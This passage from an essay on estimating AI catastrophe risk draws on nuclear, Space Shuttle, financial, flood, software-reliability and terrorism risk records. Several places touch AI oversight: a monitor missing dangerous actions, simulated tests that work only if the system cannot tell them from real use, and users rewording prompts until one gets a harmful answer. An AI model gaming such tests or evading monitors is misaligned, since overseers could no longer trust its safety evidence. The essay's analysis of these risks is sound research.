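Even the 6.25% average depends on drawing the value for each step separately. Suppose an optimist answers 10% to every question and a pessimist answers 90%. The optimist's four answers multiply to 0.01% and the pessimist's to 66%. If one of them is right and we can't tell which, the risk is 33%. A simulation that draws each answer separately gives 6.25%, mostly because it combines the two experts' answers in ways that neither believes.

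Real experts are less uniform than that, but people who expect AI to be hard to align may well also expect it to be hard to stop. The model built on Carlsmith's steps treats them as independent, although *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* acknowledges that they probably aren't. In the cyber models, Murray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by taking all the values in each simulation run from one expert. This preserves the links between each expert's answers, but an expert can still misjudge how the steps are related.

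The choice of structure can change the result even more. A chain like Carlsmith's assumes that several things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Other researchers, including Nate Soares, think that several things must go right to prevent one. Suppose we reverse the example, so that humanity survives only if four safeguards all work, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of working. The median risk of catastrophe is then 99.2%, and more uncertainty about the safeguards raises it instead of lowering it.

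*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives reasons for both structures. Humanity has survived earlier threats without meeting a fixed list of conditions, which counts against the list of safeguards, but many companies may build dangerous systems, and a single failure could be enough. The article recommends treating the structure as uncertain too, and suggests merging some of Carlsmith's steps because a long chain is more likely to omit alternative routes. The number of steps also matters if people are reluctant to give extreme answers, since six steps at 80% each give 26%, while three give 51%.

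### What the steps reveal and what the list leaves out

Splitting the estimate into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two experts who say 1% and 20% can compare their estimates for each step and may find they differ mainly on whether anyone could stop a misbehaving system. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes how a shared model like this ended a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Of 22 organizations, including oil companies and environmental groups, 20 agreed on one plan.

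Researchers can also test some of the steps. They can measure whether AI helps novices carry out part of an attack, or how often a monitor misses a dangerous action, as Anthropic did when it replayed its security incidents. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures don't change, reviewers can see that something is wrong with it. The last steps before a catastrophe are much harder to test. Nobody can run trials of whether humanity stops an AI system in time, so researchers have to rely on judgment for that factor, even if they measure the others well.

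The list of pathways is still incomplete. Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, so they aim to sample the possibilities systematically. Murray and colleagues chose their nine scenarios partly because such attacks had been common, and dropped those that seemed unrealistic. That is reasonable for estimating next year's cybercrime, but it leaves out the unprecedented events that matter most for a worst case. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new threats would require a different approach. Even a threat that someone can imagine is difficult to include if nobody has attempted it, because the estimate multiplies the number of attackers without AI, which is zero, by the increase due to AI.

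If p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the listed pathways and r is the probability of a catastrophe by any other route, then

P(catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ + r

This holds even if the pathways are related. But an analyst who leaves out r no longer has an upper bound. If the estimates for the listed pathways are correct, the true probability is at least as high as the largest of them, and it could be far higher than their sum. Describing the listed pathways in more detail does not help estimate r.

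An upper bound could instead come from a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If its claims would together rule out a catastrophe by any route, the chance of a catastrophe is at most the chance that at least one claim is false. This avoids having to list every route to catastrophe, but Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in a safety case's conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it. With ten claims, each with a 0.1% chance of being false, the upper bound is 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require 99.99% confidence in each claim, including claims about what people will do with the system.

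## How estimates of extreme risk have fared in other fields

Nuclear engineers have built scenario models for half a century, and reactors have run long enough to check some of the results. The American Nuclear Society recounts that in 1957, before such models existed, US officials asked experts how likely it was that a reactor would lose its coolant and that both the emergency cooling and the containment would fail. The answers came to about 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and the officials admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. By the rule of three, it would take about 3 million reactor-years without such an accident to show from observation alone that the risk was that low.

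The first modern, full-scope assessment of reactor risk, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), put the risk of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared that figure with the world record up to the end of 2012. They counted three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 15,080 reactor-years. That is about 1 in 5,000, or four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right for all these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 4%.

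They add that the first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, which suggests that the early risk was ten times the prediction. This second comparison is less convincing because it covers a period chosen to include both accidents.

The observed rate also depends on which accidents and reactors one counts. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) collects several counts that researchers made after Fukushima and adds one for the United States.

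| Reactors and accidents counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors, long list of accidents | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| All power reactors, shorter list | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Boiling water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| US light water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 |

The third row counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as separate accidents, although one tsunami caused them all.

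Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, reject all these rates as a basis for regulation. The calculation treats all reactors as interchangeable, although the operators' own models show risks that differ more than tenfold between US plants, and it ignores the changes operators made after each accident. Those models put the risk of core damage, a somewhat milder state than a melt, at between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. At that median, US reactors had a 17% chance of at least one such accident in 3,840 reactor-years, and one occurred. The US record is compatible with the models, but also with a risk ten times higher.

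The NRC's argument works well for deciding whether a particular plant needs another pump, but it is a weaker defense of the totals. If every accident leads to repairs that make the old record irrelevant, no accident can count against the models. Siu and colleagues concede that analysts should re-examine their methods when the models differ greatly from the world record.

Estimates for individual parts of the models have held up much better than the totals. The NRC found that the failure rates of individual components generally agreed with operating experience. Experts' guesses about how often accident sequences would begin were, if anything, too high. The larger errors came from what the models left out. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked the instruments to see what was wrong, and at Chernobyl they took actions that no analyst had modeled. Analysts began to model fires in detail only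 after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and a French study around 1990 showed that a reactor could be about as dangerous during a shutdown as at full power. The NRC later warned readers to view any core damage figure below 1 in 100,000 with caution because of what the analysis might omit. Some models of new reactor designs still give figures as low as 1 in 25 million.

### The Space Shuttle

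In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely such a loss had been. Working engineers said about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

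The managers hadn't derived their number from any record. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection of parts and careful inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that these rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

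Officials had also treated near failures as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal to a depth of a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that the seal failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the seal to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so they could not know that it would stop at a third the next time.

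Benjamin and colleagues list several other estimates, which the table sets beside Feynman's two.

| Estimate | Basis | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | engineering judgment | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1983 | failure data | 1 in 35 |
| Managers, 1986 | no record | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, 1986 | experience | 1 in 100 |
| 1995 | partial risk assessment | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | partial risk assessment | 1 in 234 |
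| 2003 to 2010 | full risk assessments | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 |

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one every 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two was 39% under the engineers' estimate of 1 loss in 100 flights, and about 1 in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

The early flights were more dangerous than the average. In 2011 NASA recalculated the risks using what it had learned since. collectSPACE reports that it found a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's. If these figures are right, even the engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of ten. The new estimates may be too high, though, because at those odds the first 24 flights had only a 7% chance of all succeeding.

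Benjamin and colleagues used another version of this analysis to examine what a careful assessment could have found in advance. They removed the lessons NASA learned from Challenger and from the loss of Columbia in 2003, which lowered the calculated risk just before Challenger's last flight by about 80%. Engineers already knew that seals could fail in the cold and that foam could strike the vehicle, but they had underestimated both dangers.

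Successful flights did little to reduce the Space Shuttle's risk. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed its main causes, and that it then fell in steps after accidents. The calculated risk also rose by about 80% when NASA complied with a workplace safety directive to stop using Freon to apply the foam, because more debris then struck the vehicle.

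Feynman also estimated the risk from faults that nobody had found yet. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so he put the risk from unknown faults alone at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA managers estimated the total engine risk at 1 in 100,000. An AI developer that counted severe surprises per thousand hours of agent use could make a similar estimate, but only for surprises as severe as those it had already seen.

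### Banks, a heatwave and a tsunami

Banks measure trading risk with value-at-risk, a loss that they expect to exceed on, for example, only one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. UBS exceeded its figure on dozens of days across 2007 and 2008. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. Under a bell curve, one such move has a probability of less than 1 in 10^137, so the bell curve was clearly the wrong model. Many of the estimates were based on data from a few calm years, and the mortgage securities at the center of the crisis had never been through a large nationwide fall in house prices. Investors who held the same assets also rushed to sell them at the same time.

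Extrapolation also failed for weather in June 2021, even though weather does not react to forecasts and its records are much longer. Lytton, a village in British Columbia, reached 49.6°C, which beat the previous Canadian record by 4.6 degrees. Analysts had fitted curves to the region's earlier temperatures, and the heat exceeded the maximum implied by some of those with a negative ξ, even when they allowed for the warming climate. Such a maximum depends heavily on the estimate of ξ. It lies 5σ above the threshold if ξ is −0.2 and 10σ above if ξ is −0.1, and a few decades of summer temperatures are often not enough data to tell which value is right.

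The estimates made before the March 2011 earthquake off Tohoku, in northeastern Japan, failed because they assumed too low a maximum. Official hazard assessments put the maximum for that coast at roughly magnitude 8, based mainly on earthquakes from the past few centuries. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of about 9 and released around thirty times as much energy as a magnitude 8 earthquake. The operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 meters, but the tsunami was about 14 meters high. Geologists had already found evidence of larger waves in sand that a tsunami carried far inland in the year 869. In 2008 the operator itself had calculated a possible wave of more than 15 meters, but it treated that result as too uncertain to act on.

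### Where tail estimates have worked

In 1953 a storm surge broke through the Dutch dykes and killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. A government committee then had statisticians extrapolate from decades of measured sea levels, and it set a standard that defenses on the most populous part of the coast should withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. The sea has not broken through those defenses since.

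This record suggests the decision was a success, but it is weak evidence that the estimated probability was right. By the rule of three, about seventy years without a breach gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 4% a year on the chance of one, hundreds of times higher than the standard. The Dutch could act on an unproven estimate because building a dyke higher than necessary costs money but does little other harm.

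Commercial aviation has better evidence. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft's critical systems occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a critical system just meeting this target would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over the thirty-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Airlines fly so much that a bad design usually becomes apparent within a few years. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, crashed twice in its first two years of service, and regulators grounded it until Boeing changed the design.

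Dyke builders and aviation regulators have long records of processes whose physics doesn't change, although climate change is now weakening this advantage for dyke builders. They also see many small failures for every large one, such as high water that stays below the top of a dyke or a cracked part that an inspector finds in time, and they revise their estimates and standards after a surprise. Lotteries have an even greater advantage because the mechanism of the draw is fully known. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions them as proof that people can calculate probabilities below 1 in a million.

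AI developers have many small failures and can revise their methods after each one, but they lack a long record and a stable process.

### How often estimates fail

Famous failures don't show how often tail estimates fail, because they are a selected sample. Extreme events will sometimes exceed even a correct estimate. If the hundred-year flood is estimated correctly at each of a thousand independent river gauges, about ten gauges will record a flood at least that large in an average year, and newspapers will report those ten.

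Fuller samples still show that people tend to underestimate the risk of new systems. Benjamin and colleagues tabulated launches for 19 families of rocket that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among families with at least five launches, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. For the three families with the most useful histories, they estimated how much of the early risk came from faults that the designers did not know about or had underrated. The early risk was about ten times what known faults would explain for the Soviet Soyuz family, and about three times for the American Atlas. For Delta, known faults explained the early risk, because its designers had started from an earlier rocket and replaced the parts that had failed.

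These ratios are rough because nobody had made a risk assessment for most of the rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known part of the risk from the shape of the failure record. They report gaps of similar size elsewhere, about a factor of six for hydromechanical devices and three for army equipment, though both figures assume that improved technology halved the failure rate. NASA has also underestimated costs. The Hubble telescope's final cost, adjusted for inflation, was about 3.3 times the first estimate.

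Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for such risks before comparing a calculated figure with a safety target. With a tenfold margin, a new system with a calculated risk of 1 in 10,000 would count as 1 in 1,000. The evidence supports a margin of that size for machines built from parts with known failure rates, but AI systems are not built that way. AI systems do share several features that Benjamin and colleagues associate with larger gaps, including new technology, designs scaled up beyond past experience and pressure to meet deadlines.

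### When the argument itself may be wrong

A multiplier is of little use when a calculation gives 1 in a billion, because the calculation is far more likely to contain a mistake than the event is to happen. Ord and colleagues put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe. A risk report gives only the probability of X if the report's argument is sound, and the total probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

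Suppose a report arrives at 1 in a billion, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. Then

P(X) = 10^(−9) × 0.999 + 10^(−3) × 10^(−3) ≈ 10^(−6)

The total is about 1 in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, and a more precise calculation would affect only the first.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Calculations go wrong even when lives depend on them. Across several hospital studies, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involved a dosing error. A correct calculation can also rest on a bad model. In 1954 American physicists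 expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the underlying theory is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One danger was strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Physicists used the survival of stars under natural cosmic rays to put the risk from an American collider below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the bound on the risk.

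After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw in the argument, which had not allowed for the anthropic shadow. Their corrected bound was 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The flaw had not hidden a danger, but nobody knew that during those five years. P(X | flawed) can therefore sometimes be tiny.

For the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, Ord and colleagues start from the risk that society might accept. If it would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think a figure that low needs its own supporting argument. By contrast, *Judicial Review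 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote CERN's main analysis of black holes, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. With the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the total risk could be that low only if the probability of disaster given a flaw were below 1 in 10^36.

Doubt about an argument that puts a risk at 1 in a billion should raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Doubt could move a middling probability in either direction, and it would lower an estimate of near-certain doom. Ord and colleagues also respond to the objection that their own reasoning may be flawed. They answer that even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% would still raise the estimate from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

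The formula matters less for estimates of a few percent. If a model estimates a 2% risk of an AI catastrophe, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can't raise the total risk above 2.1%. But a flaw in a model of AI risk is far more likely than that. If the model has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is between zero and 20%, the total could be between 1% and 11%.

As with a safety case, someone who doesn't know how likely X is if the estimate is flawed has to allow for P(X | flawed) = 1, so their upper bound on P(X) can't be lower than the chance of a flaw.

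A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons than the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If a tenth of the flaws are common to both, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. CERN's physicists combined arguments in this way. They argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate would lose their electric charge only if known physics were wrong, and that any dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars. Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any one of the arguments.

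Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, applies similar reasoning to aircraft. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, but the other 10% have a risk of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. If the manufacturer could also show that the risk would be at most 1 in 10,000 even if its main claim were wrong, the bound would fall to about 1 in 100,000. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask for such backup claims when the main claim is uncertain.

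Safe operation lowers the bound further. Suppose nothing is known about how bad the bad 10% are. After n flights without an accident, the most worrying possibility is an accident risk of about 1/n, since a much higher one would probably have shown itself already. A design that bad had about a 37% chance of getting through those n flights, so the bad models contribute at most about

10% × 37% × 1/n ≈ 0.04/n

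The bound is 4 in 100,000 after a thousand flights and 4 in 100 million after a million, when most of it comes from the original claim. Aviation reached its present level of confidence partly through flights like these, where a wrong estimate could kill hundreds of people but not a tenth of humanity.

Developers writing AI safety cases can also choose how much to claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* separates the probability of safety that a developer claims from the confidence that the argument is right. A claim that a system poses no cyber risk, held with 90% confidence, guarantees only a 90% chance of safety. A weaker claim, that harm has at most a 1% chance of exceeding some limit, held with 97% confidence, guarantees a 96% chance that harm stays within that limit.

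### What testing can certify

Software makes this harder because it fails when an input reaches a design fault, not because it wears out, and testers can't find the fault by increasing the load until something breaks. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a flight-control program whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 1 in a billion. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

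Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to examine whether testers could save time by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The flight-control requirement corresponds to about 3 in a quadrillion per input. If the trend continued perfectly, testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

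Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair removes a fault that mattered less. In one command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

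Engineers often make hardware more reliable by adding spare parts. A similar approach for software is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, which then vote on the output. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 uses and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million uses. Experiments have found a much smaller benefit. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too.

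If tests may not be independent, a long record without failures can even reduce confidence in a system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculates the lowest confidence in an upper bound on the probability of failure that is consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs, when those beliefs allow that tests may resemble one another. As tests without failure accumulate, this confidence rises to a maximum and then falls toward zero. A good but imperfect program would eventually fail one of many independent tests, while a worse program could pass them all if each test merely repeated the last. An extremely long run of successes therefore begins to favor the explanation that the tests were all alike.

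*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, shows that no single set of prior beliefs is the most pessimistic for every question. The beliefs that give the worst case for the expected failure rate can give an optimistic answer about how confident to be in an upper bound. An assessor therefore has to decide which question to answer before choosing a cautious assumption.

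The lowest failure rate that anyone can certify for software depends on the system and the evidence, and it changes as both improve. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, though some readers have taken this work to set one. They also noted that requirements had tightened faster than the ability to check them. The requirement for a proposed British reactor's protection system was at most one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than for an earlier plant.

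Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input in real use and can be tested quickly on each one. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years, and with one input a month they shrink to 16 days. An AI system may only rarely face a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so a developer could in principle simulate many years of such opportunities within weeks. The resulting bound would be valid only if the simulated opportunities covered the real ones and the system could not tell the two apart.

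## When the estimate changes the risk

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do, unlike the height of a river, which does not change when an engineer publishes a flood estimate. People who read a forecast of AI risk may take precautions or abandon them. Attackers look for whatever the defenses have missed, and AI developers speed up or slow down depending on what their rivals are doing. Any of these responses can make an estimate wrong, even if it was correct before anyone saw it.

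### A forecast that people act on

Suppose that alarm leads to precaution, so that publishing an estimate r makes the true risk

R(r) = 0.2 × e^(−10r)

Suppose that people who are told the risk is zero take no precautions, and the risk is then 20%. If the published estimate is 20%, they are alarmed enough to take precautions that lower the risk to 2.7%. If the estimate is 1%, they take few precautions and the risk is still 18%. Only an estimate of about 8.5% turns out to be correct, because the precautions it prompts lower the risk to about 8.5%.

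An upper bound is easier to get right here than a best estimate, because any published figure above 8.5% is higher than the risk that results. But nobody can safely tighten the bound afterwards. If an analyst published 20%, saw the risk fall to 2.7% and then announced a new bound of 3%, people would relax and the risk would climb to 15%.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of feedback made it impossible to forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. On a square graph of the true risk against the published risk, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where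 the two are equal.

If the response to a published estimate is abrupt, there may be no correct estimate. Suppose a government bans an AI system once the published estimate of its risk reaches 5%, and the true risk is 10% without the ban and 1% with it. Any estimate below 5% leaves the risk at 10%, and any estimate of 5% or more lowers it to 1%, so every estimate is wrong.

A high estimate can also raise the risk. Governments might take it as proof of how powerful AI is and race to build it first, or they might announce a safeguard that doesn't work and make everyone complacent. Suppose the risk is 2% for published estimates up to 5%, climbs steadily to 20% as the estimate goes from 5% to 15%, and stays there for higher estimates. Estimates of 2%, 8.75% and 20% would then each be correct if published and believed. One forecaster could publish 2% and another 20%, and whichever one people believed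 would turn out to be right. A higher estimate also wouldn't always be a safer upper bound. Publishing 5% would give a valid bound because the risk would stay at 2%, but publishing 10% would push the risk up to 11%.

### Performative prediction

Computer scientists now study this feedback as performative prediction. The original paper, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining the model on the new outcomes, and Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges. One condition is that the outcomes don't respond too strongly to the predictions.

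In the first example, an analyst who kept replacing the published figure with the latest true risk would publish 20%, 2.7%, 15%, 4.3%, 13% and so on, slowly approaching 8.5%. If people reacted twice as strongly, with −20r in the exponent, the correct estimate would be 6%, but the revisions would end up alternating between about 0.6% and 18%.

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction stable if it is the best prediction of the outcomes it brings about, as 8.5% is here. A stable prediction may not have the smallest error, because another prediction might bring about outcomes that are easier to predict. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who published 8.5% would expect to score 0.078. Publishing about 17% would cut the true risk to 3.7% and the expected score to 0.053. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would therefore have a reason to exaggerate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner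 call this steering, as distinct from learning. The exaggeration would save lives in this case, but a bank could also improve its default forecasts by charging interest rates so high that nobody could repay their loans.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can reach a form of accuracy even when outcomes respond abruptly, provided that the forecasts can be random. In the example of the ban, the forecaster could publish a shade under 5% four times out of nine and exactly 5% the other five times. The average risk would be

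(4 × 10% + 5 × 1%) ÷ 9 = 5%

which matches the forecasts. But the government would then be banning systems at random. Perdomo shows more generally that such forecasts can match the outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation between cases.

None of this helps much with a catastrophe, because Perdomo's method relies on repeated outcomes. Its error shrinks with the square root of their number, so getting within about one percentage point takes something like 10,000 cases. The theory also assumes that the same forecast always produces the same response, but a second warning of 20% might cause much less alarm than the first, especially if people thought the first had been wrong.

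### When everyone reacts at once

People in financial markets have to respond to one another as well as to a forecast. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) illustrate the danger this creates with London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed violently moments after it opened in June 2000. If a thousand people walk independently, the chance that they all step in time is practically zero. But when the bridge moved slightly, perhaps in a gust of wind, everyone on it adjusted their stance at the same moment, which moved it further. Danielsson and Shin conclude that a large enough crowd on the bridge was almost certain to end up in step.

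In later tests, the swaying increased only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then sharply when ten more joined. Measurements taken with fewer people on the bridge would have given almost no warning of this.

Value-at-risk models can have the same effect on banks. Many banks hold similar investments and use similar models, so when prices fall, the models lead them all to sell at once, which pushes prices down further. Danielsson and Shin compare the usual approach to risk with roulette, where no bet affects the wheel, and argue that a market in crisis is more like poker, where the players' bets affect the outcome.

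Their main example is the stock market crash of October 1987. Some funds protected themselves by following a rule to sell shares as prices fell. Formal programs of this kind covered only about 3% of the market's value. In the three trading days before the crash, prices fell by about 10% and the rules required around $12 billion of sales, but the funds sold only about $4 billion. This left them with a large backlog to sell when the market opened on Monday, October 19.

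Such feedback is a particular problem for extreme value statistics, which are used to estimate the chance of a huge fall from the pattern of moderate ones. Danielsson and Shin argue that when many traders have borrowed heavily to make the same bet, a moderate fall is highly unlikely. Either prices hold or everyone rushes to get out of the bet, as on October 7 and 8, 1998, when the dollar dropped from 131 to 112 yen. A column on the website Models and Risk adds that crises do most of their damage when banks suddenly stop pursuing profit and start trying to survive, so statistics from normal times don't describe how banks will behave in a crisis.

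*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) defines the equilibrium risk in a market as the level at which the risk traders perceive produces an equal actual risk. This is the same kind of self-consistent value as the 8.5% above.

AI developers could amplify one another's decisions in a similar way. Suppose two companies each cut 0.8 weeks of safety testing for every week the other cuts. If the first company cuts one week for some unrelated reason, it will end up cutting about 2.8 weeks in total, and its rival about 2.2. If each company fully matched the other's cuts, both would keep cutting until no testing was left. A risk estimate based on a period when neither company was in a hurry would leave out this effect.

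### Attackers who choose their targets

The US Department of Homeland Security has assessed terrorism risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do, much as SaferAI's models do for cyberattacks. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that this method suits earthquakes but not attacks by people who may react to the analysis.

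They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. Terrorists who know the ranking avoid the top two, where they expect defenses, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to work. They choose the middle one, so the ranking is wrong however the experts order the attacks. Other terrorists might not know what would work and try whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed. The experts are then always right, but a random ranking would be too if the terrorists followed it.

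Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attackers may still learn things the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the toll of one attack to 100,000 or of both to 200,000.

If the attackers know only what the defender knows, they will choose B. Concentrating the defenses on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for splitting them. But if the attackers can find out in advance whether B would work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. Splitting the defenses then saves 576,000 lives on average, while concentrating them on B still saves 540,000.

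The chance that the attackers choose A is zero, 30% or 40%, depending on what they can find out, and the defender may not know which figure applies. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defense that limits the expected loss across the whole range. An upper bound on the probability of attack A would likewise have to be at least 40%.

Past attacks can mislead the defender too. The table shows an invented record from the same article.

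| Attackers | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% of 1,100 | 11% of 1,011 |
| Elite | 50% of 1,000 | 91% of 11 |
| Ordinary | 5% of 100 | 10% of 1,000 |

B works about twice as well as A for both elite and ordinary attackers. A looks more dangerous in the first row only because elite attackers have nearly always used it. A defender who saw only that row would strengthen the defenses against A. If the new defenses led every attacker to switch to B, and these rates held, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%.

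Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), in which Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defend the use of attack probabilities, partly because words are even less reliable. A 1951 US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and when one of its authors asked the others what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Ezell and colleagues accept that attackers adapt, and propose estimating each probability on the assumption that the present defenses stay in place, then re-estimating it whenever the defenses change. They also admit that it is nearly impossible to know whether attackers have noticed a new defense and adjusted to it, so they would show decision-makers the old and new estimates side by side.

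*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) replies that analysts can't allow for what attackers know if the attackers know more than the analysts do. This is a strong objection to treating such an estimate as an upper bound, but a weaker one to using it to set rough priorities. Someone has to decide where to put the guards, and a number with stated assumptions is at least clearer than a phrase like "serious possibility".

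Attacks on AI systems raise the same difficulty, because users who want a harmful answer keep trying new wordings until one works. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) classifies such attacks on machine learning models as a form of performative prediction.

### The restrictions of 2026

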